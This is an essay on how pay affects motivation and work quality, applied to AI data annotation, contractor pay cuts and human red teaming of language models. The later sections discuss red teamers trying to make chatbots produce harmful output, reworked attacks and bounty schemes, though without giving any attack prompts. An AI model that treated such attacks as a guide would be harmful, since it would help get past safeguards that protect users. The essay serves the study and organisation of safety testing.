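The crowdwork experiments were also too short to detect a slow loss of interest. Fest and colleagues' workers typed for ten minutes, and Ho and colleagues' participants compared images for about nine. A bonus can easily make someone look more closely for that long, but an annotator who starts a project out of curiosity may need weeks of piecework before they stop caring whether the dose is right. The experiments are therefore good evidence that money does not quickly make crowdworkers careless, but much weaker evidence about how it affects a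 doctor in the third month of a labelling contract.

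## What happens when pay is very low, cut or withdrawn

Within the first few months of a contract, a marketplace may end a bonus, lower the rate, or close the project and offer similar work for less. Such changes are a good test of whether pay weakens interest in the work, since any loss of interest may not show until pay falls. If a bonus has weakened people's interest, they should do less after it ends than people who never had one. Standard economics predicts that both groups will do the same amount, because they now have the same incentives.

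Very low pay provides another test. A bonus of a cent or two is hardly worth working for, so if people work less when they can earn one, something about the offer must have discouraged them.

### Small payments compared with none

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported that people performed worse when paid a small amount than when paid nothing, and better when paid a larger amount than a small one. The working-paper version, *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), lists every participant's result. In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions like those in a university entrance test. Everyone received 60 shekels, then about $17, for taking part.

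| Extra pay per correct answer | Average correct answers | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Nobody in the two better-paid groups scored below 16, so students who did probably hardly tried. Without them, the average is 33.1 for no pay and 30.7 for 0.1 shekel, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The tiny payment seems mainly to have led more students to give up altogether.

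Even with everyone included, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between those two groups about 9% of the time. Scores also varied widely within each group. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the largest gap between any two groups' median scores was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group.

In the second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who could keep 1% of their total collected 154, and those who could keep 10% collected 219. Nine of the 30 pairs in the 1% group brought back nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs.

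This time the strongest performers differed too. The ten best unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and the ten best pairs on 1% averaged 316, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers tested each rate of pay on only two groups of 15 pairs, so one unenthusiastic group could have lowered the average a lot.

Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each earned 1 shekel for every question a test-taker got right and could offer the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it as an incentive. Of the 53, 46 chose to offer the incentive, so they gave up money for what was probably worse work. A project manager who adds a token bonus could easily make the same mistake.

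### What an offer of pay tells a worker

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003) explain how pay could put people off a task even if they have no particular need for autonomy. They argue that an employer often knows more about the task than the worker does, so the worker treats the offer of a reward as a clue. If the employer has to pay extra, the worker may infer that the task is unpleasant.

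In their model, a worker takes on a task if

*θ*(*V* + *b*) ≥ *c*

Here *θ* (theta) is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the worker apart from any reward, *b* is the bonus for success and *c* is the burden of the effort. A bonus raises the left-hand side directly. But the worker has to estimate *c*, and a bonus can raise that estimate.

Suppose an annotator can take on an optional comparison in an unfamiliar subject. They have a 50% chance of getting it right, would value that at $4, and expect the effort to cost them $1.50. Without a bonus, the expected benefit is $2, so they accept. A 50-cent bonus for a correct answer raises the expected benefit to $2.25, but if it also makes them suspect the comparison is tedious and raises their estimate of the cost to $2.40, they will decline. A $3 bonus raises the expected benefit to $3.50, so they will accept even if they now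 expect the effort to cost $3. When that bonus ends, the expected benefit falls back to $2 while their estimate of the cost stays at $3, so they decline a task they would once have done without a bonus.

The example reproduces both patterns that interest psychologists, but the 50-cent bonus does not quite fit the model, because a well-informed employer would never offer a bonus that costs money and gets less work done. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, among the bonuses such employers do offer, a larger one always produces more effort while it lasts. Their model therefore explains what happens after a reward ends better than it explains the Haifa students' results, unless employers misjudge their offers, as 46 of the 53 students did.

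Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe another reading of the Haifa results, in which payment tells people that the activity is for earning money. People then compare the amount with what they could earn from similar activities, and 3 cents looks low. This seems less likely on an annotation marketplace, where everyone knows from the start that they are working for money.

In the model, pay should do harm only when the employer knows something the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer a reward if the task is dull or the worker is weak. Bénabou and Tirole think these conditions are less common in standardised jobs, where everyone gets the same terms and already knows roughly what the work is like. An annotator who is new to a secretive client's project might take an unusually high rate as a sign that the work is dull, but after three months they will know how dull it is. An invitation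 to a better-paid expert project may even be encouraging, if marketplaces reserve such projects for people they trust.

In the model, an unexpected bonus can also increase motivation, because the worker learns from it that the employer valued the result. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts no change.

In the model, employers offer the largest rewards for work that people would otherwise be least willing to do. A marketplace that pays most for its dullest projects may therefore find its worst labels on its best-paid work, even if the higher pay improved those labels. It could easily misread these records as evidence that higher pay makes labels worse.

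### A larger test of very low pay

*What Motivates Effort?* (2017) tested very low pay on MTurk, where the participants were already working for money. DellaVigna and Pope paid 9,861 people $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point for each pair of presses. They randomly assigned about 550 people to each of 18 versions of the task, five of which differed only in the bonus.

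| Bonus on top of $1 | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

The lowest bonus was worth a cent or two to most people, yet it raised effort by 24%, more than half the increase seen when people could earn about $2. It also reduced giving up, which low pay had increased in Haifa. Without a bonus, 20% of people scored under 1,000 points, compared with fewer than 8% with any of these bonuses.

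Before releasing the results, DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts how people had performed with no bonus and with bonuses of 1 and 10 cents per 100 points, then asked them to predict the other results. About 35% expected the lowest bonus to produce less effort than no bonus, and the average forecast for that bonus was more than 200 points too low. A simple economic model fitted to the same three results predicted 1,893 points, ten more than people scored.

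The experts may have remembered the most famous experiments. DellaVigna and Pope found six earlier papers that compared very low pay with none, with mixed results. On average, very low pay reduced effort by a negligible 0.06 standard deviations. When they gave more weight to the more often cited papers, the reduction grew to 0.44.

People who press two keys for ten minutes have little interest in the task to lose, and DellaVigna and Pope accept that crowding-out theory might not predict any harm in such a case. They also measured speed, because the task can't be done more or less thoughtfully. The experiment is good evidence that a token bonus will not make bored annotators stop trying, but it doesn't show whether the same bonus would put off a doctor who is curious about a model's mistakes.

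DellaVigna and Pope gave some people an unexpected 40 cents in appreciation, regardless of their score. These people averaged 1,602 points, a much smaller gain than the one-cent payment produced. The surprise raise on oDesk had a larger effect, but that job lasted four hours and the raise was worth $4 in total.

### When a bonus ends

Most experiments on withdrawing pay have used students and puzzles, but *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* (Huffman and Bognanno, 2018) studied people doing a real job. A marketing agency hired 39 workers at $18 an hour to promote a start-up's mobile payment service at a street festival. The workers had to persuade visitors to register by text message. Each message included the worker's ID number, so the researchers could count each worker's sign-ups.

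After a little over an hour, the researchers offered 20 of the promoters an extra $5 for every sign-up in the next hour and told them there would be no more bonuses that day. The other 19 worked in a separate part of the festival and heard nothing about a bonus. None of the promoters knew they were in an experiment.

| Time | Sign-ups per person, bonus group | Sign-ups per person, no bonus |
|---|---|---|
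| 11.45am to 1pm | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1pm to 2pm (bonus available) | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 2pm to 3pm | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3pm to 4pm | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 4pm to 5pm | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Half of each group was on a break at any moment between 2pm and 3pm, so the table doubles the sign-ups for that hour. The $5 bonus more than doubled output while it lasted. In the last two hours, the people who had received it signed up far fewer visitors than those who had not, as crowding out predicts.

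The evidence counts against fatigue as the explanation for the drop after the bonus hour. Huffman and Bognanno surveyed 34 of the promoters afterwards and found no significant difference in how tired the two groups said they had been at 1pm, 3pm or 5pm. Of those who had received the bonus, 85% said that they never got tired from the bonus hour or that the lunch break had been enough rest. The drop remained when the researchers excluded the other 15%. The promoters who had signed up the most visitors during the bonus hour also did not slow down more than the rest.

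When the researchers asked people how the bonus had affected their enjoyment later in the day, 53% said it had made the work less fun and about 35% said it had made it more fun. These figures are approximate, because the published percentages add up to 114 even though people could choose only one of four answers. But they suggest the same bonus can weaken some people's motivation and strengthen other people's.

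The drop was especially large among people who scored high on conscientiousness in a personality test, and smaller among more extraverted people. If annotators are similar, a temporary bonus could reduce care most among the people whose labels a buyer most wants. This part of the analysis is exploratory, though, and divides a very small sample into even smaller groups.

A bigger weakness is that everyone with the bonus worked on three blocks of the street and everyone else on the next three. If the crowd on the first three blocks thinned out or lost interest earlier in the afternoon, sign-ups would have fallen there without any change in motivation. Huffman and Bognanno argue that this is unlikely because about 60,000 people attended and the two areas had a similar mix of stalls. They could adjust for a difference between the areas that lasted all day, but not for one that appeared only after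 3pm.

Huffman and Bognanno mention that the promoters may also have had a rough idea of a fair day's work. The totals fit this surprisingly well: counting the actual sign-ups during the hour of breaks, both groups averaged about 12 per person over the afternoon. Someone who had signed up seven people in an hour may have felt that they had done their share, and might have started the next morning as willing as ever. Crowding out would predict a slow start the next morning too, but the job lasted only one day, so these explanations could not be tested against each other that way.

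The bonus was poor value for the start-up, whatever caused the drop. It cost about $33.50 per promoter. The bonus group had started more slowly, so if its sign-ups would otherwise have followed the other group's pattern, the bonus produced two or three extra sign-ups per person over the whole day, at roughly $13 each.

### When people expected the pay to continue

The promoters knew when their bonus would end. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce instead tested what happens when pay stops without warning. They had reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and thought many were incomplete because the researchers had not reported a full set of performance measures. They also suspected that some participants did less after losing their pay because they had expected to keep it.

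In their field experiment, students tasted and evaluated cookies, a task they clearly enjoyed, since they were willing to do it for nothing. Some students received pay in the first session but unexpectedly received none in the second. The amount of work, its speed and the number of people who quit fitted standard economics better than crowding out. Some more speculative evidence suggested that unmet expectations about pay had made the work worse.

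Crowding out should do more damage to a task that people enjoy than to a job they do for the wage. The two experiments suggest the opposite, because output fell sharply among the promoters but showed no clear drop among the cookie tasters. Disappointment does not explain the difference either, since only the promoters had fair warning. But the experiments are so different, and one of them so small (39 people), that the contrast may not mean much.

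The tentative result on quality matters more for annotation than the firmer one on output. Being careful could make almost no difference to the promoters' work, but it can affect how someone evaluates a cookie or explains why one chatbot answer is better. A marketplace that counted only finished tasks after a pay cut could miss a drop in quality.

### Pay cuts on annotation marketplaces

In November 2025, Mercor ended a large project called Musen. According to Forbes, the contractors used content from Meta's apps to train AI to identify people and products in short videos. Mercor's managers had told them in October that the project would probably run until at least December. Business Insider reported that Mercor cited "project scope changes" and soon offered contractors similar work on a project called Nova. Nova paid $16 an hour, 24% less than Musen's $21.

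At its peak, more than 5,000 people worked on Musen. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor called some of the information inaccurate, without saying which details, and stressed that its work is temporary. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, two contractors told reporters that the offer of work on Nova explained the lower rate and promised a steadier supply of tasks and a higher limit on weekly hours.

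For some contractors, that could have made up for the cut. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need just over 39 hours on Nova to earn the same. But Musen had paused at times in its last weeks, and someone who had been getting only 20 hours would need about 26. Both would still earn less per hour, so whether they felt worse off may have depended on whether they judged their pay by the hour or by the week.

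Contractors for Scale AI, which owns Outlier, have described similar changes. For *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, Business Insider interviewed five current and former contractors and saw internal correspondence. The contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work, and according to the article, contractors were increasingly leaving. Because pay and workloads fell together, the departures don't show how many people would have stayed at the lower rate if they had still had plenty of work.

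Unpaid onboarding can act as a hidden pay cut. Suppose a project pays $20 an hour after five hours of unpaid training. If the project provides 30 hours of paid work, the annotator earns about $17 an hour, counting the training. If the client cancels it after ten paid hours, they earn about $13. The advertised rate is $20 in both cases, so the annotator may find out what they actually earned per hour only after doing the work.

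An unpaid qualification test differs from the Haifa experiment's no-pay condition because passing it can lead to paid work. Suppose a two-hour test gives an annotator a 50% chance of 40 hours' work at $5 an hour more than they could earn elsewhere. The test is then worth $100 to them on average, or $50 for each hour of the test. Someone with no interest in the work therefore has a strong reason to take care over the test, and may take much less care once they have the job. A marketplace should be wary of treating careful work on an unpaid test as a sign of intrinsic motivation.

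Annotators who choose their own hours can save their work for a weekend when a temporary bonus raises rates, then take Monday off. Output will jump and then fall below normal, much as it did at the festival, even if everyone is as interested as before. Bénabou and Tirole also expect people who have had a bonus once to want one every time, perhaps in growing amounts. In an extension of their model, workers have a reason to appear unmotivated so that the employer offers more next time. If a marketplace offers a bonus whenever it is short of annotators, they may learn to wait for one.

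### Three reasons for worse labels after a cut

If labels get worse after a pay cut, annotators may have lost interest, felt let down or found something better. Bénabou and Tirole's condition helps to separate these causes if it also includes the value of the annotator's best alternative, *U*. The annotator then stays as long as

*θ*(*V* + *b*) − *c* ≥ *U*

A pay cut lowers *b*. Lost interest lowers *V* or raises *c*, and a better offer elsewhere raises *U*. The condition doesn't include disappointment, because the model assumes that what people earned last week doesn't affect how they respond to what they can earn now.

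According to cognitive evaluation theory, the original pay reduces annotators' interest in the work, and a later cut only reveals the loss. Annotators who enjoyed the work at first would have been reading less closely for some time before the cut, at least on items that the checks were likely to miss. They would also be more likely to leave after it than annotators who started out equally keen and stayed interested, since only the money would be keeping them. Restoring the old rate would not revive their interest, even if it persuaded them to return.

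If disappointment is the cause, carefulness should drop immediately after the cut, and it should drop most among people who had the most reason to expect the old rate to continue, such as the contractors who heard in October that Musen would run until December. New recruits who start at $16 have lost nothing, so they should be as careful as earlier recruits were at $21. The experiment on changing bonuses described earlier supports this account, because people worked less hard on a second task if its bonus was lower than the first task's.

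There is weaker evidence that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. DellaVigna and Pope promised some participants 40 cents for scoring 2,000 points, and told others they had 40 cents but would lose it if they scored less. The second group worked only slightly harder, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the threat of a loss may motivate people in a way that a loss they have already suffered does not.

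Better offers elsewhere should mainly affect who stays. A lawyer with clients can leave more easily than someone who depends on the marketplace for rent. Average label quality could fall or rise, depending on whether the people who leave are more or less careful than those who stay. In a longitudinal experiment with 359 MTurk workers, pay and pay rises had no substantial effect on later performance, but pay predicted who dropped out. This fits the idea that pay affects who stays more than how each person works, although the experiment tested raises rather than cuts.

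Annotators who stay after a pay cut can also become less careful because they have less to lose. In the earlier example, a failed check had to cost at least $40 to stop an annotator who cared only about money from skimming. Suppose each failed check brings a 10% chance of removal from a project with 100 hours of work left. If the project pays $21 an hour and the annotator's next-best option pays $15, removal would cost $600, so a failed check costs $60 on average and the annotator reads carefully. After a cut to $16, removal would cost only $100 and a failed check $10, so the annotator skims. This can happen even if the checks stay the same and the annotator has not lost interest or become resentful.

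| | Lost interest | Disappointed expectations | Better offers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is most likely to leave | People who used to enjoy the work | People who had counted on the old rate | People with the best alternatives |
| Care among those who stay | Was already falling before the cut | Drops at once, then may recover as people get used to the new rate | Stays the same, unless fear of removal had kept them careful |
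| New recruits at the lower rate | More careful at first than those who stayed | More careful than those who stayed | About as careful as similar people who stayed |
| If the old rate returns | Care stays low | Care recovers, unless people no longer trust the marketplace | Fewer people leave, and fear of removal returns |

A marketplace could test these predictions the next time it lowers a rate. It could keep a random tenth of its annotators on the old rate for two months and compare each person's labels with their own earlier ones, including on items that nobody would normally check. If those on the old rate were just as careless as the rest, and had been getting worse for weeks, lost interest would be the most likely explanation. A sudden drop in quality only among those on the lower rate would suggest disappointment or having less to lose. New recruits could help distinguish between these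 two, because they would have just as little to lose but would never have earned the old rate.

For a project like Musen, disappointment and less fear of being removed seem more likely than a loss of interest. Few people would tag products in short videos for fun, but thousands of annotators may have been counting on $21 an hour until Christmas.

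## Whether red teaming is different

Red teaming resembles Deci's puzzles much more than tagging products in short videos does. A red teamer has to think of something new, often learns within seconds whether it worked, and can feel clever when it does. If pay weakens interest anywhere in AI training, it should do so here, because many red teamers probably find the work somewhat interesting to begin with.

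Not all red teaming is so open-ended, though. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One worked at a social media company, on a team of four that divided up a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another worked for an outsourcing firm and said the leadership had angrily halted the attacks because it wanted the defenders to win. The first job leaves little room for autonomy, and people in the second get into trouble for doing it well.

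### What the four accounts predict

The four explanations for careless labelling lead to different predictions about red teaming, and some of those predictions depend on whether the buyer pays for each attempt or only for each verified finding.

| Account | Pay per attempt | Pay per verified finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pay erodes interest | Fewer new ideas, and less effort once the pay stops | The same, with the largest loss among people who rarely succeed |
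| Pay improves the work | More attempts, but not better ones | More and better findings |
| Nobody can observe effort | Many near-copies of the same attempt | Few wasted attempts, but little searching where success is unlikely |
| Working conditions decide quality | Poor work from people who are rushed or distressed | The same, plus the strain of hours that may earn nothing |

Self-determination theorists should worry most about paying red teamers for each successful attack. Deci and colleagues found that people lost the most interest when they received less than the full reward, which would happen often under this scheme because most attacks fail. But failure may be less discouraging in a job where everyone expects it.

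Economists would worry more about failed attacks. A successful attack is evidence that somebody tried, but a failed one could come from an hour of hard thought or a minute of typing. A developer whose red team finds nothing can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the team gave up early.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 recruited Americans held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and tried to get it to say harmful things. Of these, 307 came through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They chose their own topics, wrote a short plan before each conversation and rated their success afterwards. At each turn they also picked the more harmful of two replies, which produced preference labels.

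MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

The group made 38,961 attempts, and about 50 people accounted for some 80% of them. At the MTurk rate, those 50 would have earned roughly $1,000 each for about 620 attempts, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The busiest people may have kept going out of curiosity, for the money, or both. They were not necessarily the most successful. People rated about 35% of attempts as successful, and some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies.

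Some workers reused a single request many times and changed only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues link this to MTurk's incentives, since people there earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time. The multitask problem predicts this behavior, which could happen without any loss of interest. The hourly-paid freelancers would make a useful comparison, but there were only 17 of them and they came from a different platform.

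In surveys and informal feedback, red teamers said they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful. The published ratings of feelings come from Upwork freelancers doing a related job, reviewing other people's conversations for at least $20 an hour. Fifteen of them returned 49 surveys. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 1.73 for attentive, 0.92 for inspired and 0.31 for upset. One wrote, "These tasks are so fun, thank you".

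So people can enjoy this kind of work while being paid for it. But the surveys can't show whether they would have enjoyed it more without pay. The surveys were also optional and came from the researchers who were paying them, so unhappy reviewers may not have said so.

### How developers recruit and pay red teamers

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways developers find red teamers: networks of outside experts, in-house security teams, and bounties for anyone who reports a fault. Developers also hire contractors through marketplaces and sponsor prize competitions such as Gray Swan's. One outsourcing firm in Ren and colleagues' study recruited unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professionals.

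Chalkidis argues that developers' recent silence about how they collect human feedback raises questions about hidden labour.

Pay affects which attacks people try, as well as how many. Suppose a red teamer can either rework an attack that has succeeded before, which takes five minutes and succeeds 20% of the time, or try a new approach, which takes an hour and succeeds 10% of the time.

| Pay scheme | Average hourly earnings from reworking an old attack | Average hourly earnings from trying new approaches |
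|---|---|---|
| $2 per attempt | $24 | $2 |
| $50 per finding | $120 | $5 |
| $400 per finding, only for the first of its kind | Close to $0 | $40 |
| $30 an hour | $30 | $30 |

Paying per attempt makes reworking an old attack 12 times as profitable as trying something new. Paying per finding makes it 24 times as profitable, so in this example paying per finding narrows the search even more. The developer gets more successful attacks for its money, but most of them expose a weakness the developer already knows about.

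A bonus for the first finding of each kind reverses the incentive, but somebody has to decide which findings are new. Even judging whether an attack succeeded can be hard. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations, agreement among the reviewers and the original red teamer was only 0.32, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Success is easier to verify when the attack has a concrete goal, such as making an AI agent take a forbidden action.

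Bonuses for new findings are also risky for red teamers. Someone who tries ten new approaches in ten hours has a 35% chance of earning nothing. People with savings or another job can take that risk more easily than people with rent to pay, so a bounty may attract different people than an hourly contract would, even when it pays more on average.

Under hourly pay, red teamers earn the same whichever attack they try, so they can choose out of curiosity. But a loss of interest could also do the most damage under hourly pay, because a bored red teamer could rework old attacks all day without earning less. A large enough bonus for new findings might keep even a bored red teamer searching. Combining hourly pay with such a bonus would limit the red teamer's financial risk and still reward originality.

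The instructions can narrow the search too. Feffer and colleagues tested this with AI attackers in place of people. They wrote 45 versions of red-teaming instructions, changed nothing else about the attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk either very broadly or very specifically than when the description fell in between. Narrow instructions can produce many successful attacks, but a developer may learn nothing about the risks they leave out. Human red teamers may respond to instructions differently from AI attackers.

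### Rewards and creative work

Creativity researchers have long disagreed about how pay affects creativity. The psychologist Teresa Amabile originally argued that rewards harm it by weakening interest. She and her colleagues later revised the theory, proposing that rewards can help if they give people useful information and leave them some autonomy, or if people are already very interested in the work.

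A 2012 meta-analysis by Kristin Byron and Shalini Khazanchi found that rewards for being creative tended to improve creative performance, while rewards for finishing a task or for performing well in general tended to reduce it slightly. If this applies to red teaming, paying per attempt should make attacks slightly less inventive, and a bonus for new kinds of findings should make them more inventive.

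In *An Experimental Examination of Incentive and Sorting Effects of Pay-for-Performance*, Kim (2022) compared fixed pay with weaker and stronger performance pay. Earlier experiments had often used children, or simple tasks such as riddles and story titles. Kim recruited adults, gave them creative tasks closer to real work, and based the size of the incentives on what American companies pay. People did more creative work under performance pay than under fixed pay, and the stronger incentive helped more.

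That result is hard for self-determination theorists to explain, because they would expect the stronger incentive to do more harm. But performance pay helped much more when people had greater autonomy in the task, which fits their theory. Its advantage over fixed pay was also larger when people could choose their own pay scheme. A developer that let red teamers choose between hourly pay and bounties might benefit in the same way, because people who dislike uncertain income could choose hourly pay.

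The findings carry over only partly to red teaming. Kim tested pay for creative performance, whereas an ordinary bounty pays for any attack that works, however unoriginal. The bonus for the first finding of each kind is closer to what Kim tested. The experiment also measured performance while people could still earn the money, so it can't rule out a later loss of interest. That matters for red teamers, who may spend weeks on attacks that fail. Broader reviews of incentives have found weaker benefits for quality in interesting tasks, which is another reason not to expect too much from a bonus.

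### When the work is upsetting

A red teamer who succeeds has to read what the model produces, which may be horrifying. Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can be harder on people than content moderation because red teamers help create the material, sometimes while playing someone they despise. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code.

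Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. They showed less stress when they communicated with her only by text.

Still, much of the case rests on comparisons with other jobs, such as acting, conflict photography and content moderation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on red teaming's psychological effects. The cheerful freelancers at Anthropic show that distress is not inevitable, although they could skip any conversation after seeing a preview.

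Red teaming can be both distressing and motivating. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Each received a flat $38 for two to two and a half hours of trying to expose the same prejudice in AI models. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have found the work harder.

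Someone who quits because the material gives them nightmares has not experienced crowding out, since an unpaid volunteer could leave for the same reason. The person who quit may still enjoy finding faults and believe in the purpose of the work. A break or a change of topic might bring them back, but neither should restore interest that pay has eroded. Distress should also drive more people away from the most disturbing topics under any pay scheme, while crowding out should depend on how people are paid.

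Pay can make distress worse by giving people a reason to ignore it. Someone paid per attempt loses money if they stop for a walk, and someone paid per finding earns nothing until they have produced something harmful. Ganguli and colleagues consulted content-safety professionals, who recommended paying for time instead of setting quotas. Anthropic followed this advice for the review task, but most of its red teamers earned a fee per set of conversations.

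### Strain that changes what annotators prefer

People who stay in distressing work might also begin to judge answers differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over those that move on to practical advice. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this rater state bias.

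A strained annotator could read every word of both answers and still choose differently than they would have a month earlier. This differs from carelessness, which Liu and colleagues model as flipping a coin.

Suppose a share *p* of unstrained annotators would prefer the more comforting answer. If strained annotators provide a share *f* of the labels, and strain raises their preference for comfort by *δ* (delta), the share of all labels favouring that answer is

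*p* + *fδ*

If *p* is 50%, *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points, 53% of labels will favour the comforting answer. Collecting more labels will not bring the share back to 50%. With 100 independent labels, chance variation of about 5 points either way would hide the 3-point shift. With 10,000, the variation falls to about half a point, so the reward model learns a figure close to 53% instead of 50%.

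If annotators prefer the comforting answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, a Bradley-Terry reward model raises its score by 0.12 relative to the other answer. Training can then magnify this difference. In an idealised version, it multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer by e^(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* (lambda) sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

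Shared working conditions also make the bias harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 annotators each provide one label and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation does not change the average bias, but it makes estimates of that bias much less precise. As with a shared shortcut, checks based on agreement will not detect this problem.

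Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. They make five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional comfort grows with their total exposure to disturbing material.
- Models trained on the affected labels are most comforting in reply to messages about trauma or loneliness, and close to normal on factual questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most in their replies to distressed users.
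- Affected models offer distressed users much more comfort relative to advice.
- When it is unclear whether to refuse or offer support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction directly links exposure to what annotators prefer, and testing it would require companies' private records. The others concern models' behaviour, which a developer could also have produced on purpose. The planned pilot study would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures work, but not whether strained annotators caused any difference between the versions. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers.

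If the hypothesis is right, paying annotators to agree with one another would reward the bias, and paying them to be more careful would not remove it, since they may already be careful.

### Which predictions have support

The prediction that paying per attempt produces near-copies has the most direct support, because Anthropic's researchers saw some workers produce them. The experiments on creativity also support paying for originality rather than paying a fixed wage. There is reason to think that distress drives some red teamers away, but much less evidence about how it affects the quality of their work.

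Crowding out remains plausible, since people seem to enjoy red teaming. But none of the red-teaming studies described here randomly assigned people to different pay schemes (Feffer and colleagues' experiment varied only the instructions), so they can't show whether pay weakens that enjoyment.

A developer could run the missing test by randomly assigning red teamers to hourly pay, pay per attempt or a bonus for each new kind of finding. Reviewers who did not know each person's pay scheme would count the distinct weaknesses that person found. After a month, the developer would pay everyone only the same hourly wage and let them choose between red teaming and other work at that wage. If the bonus group found more weaknesses than the hourly group but then chose red teaming less often, the bonus would have improved the work while weakening their interest in it.
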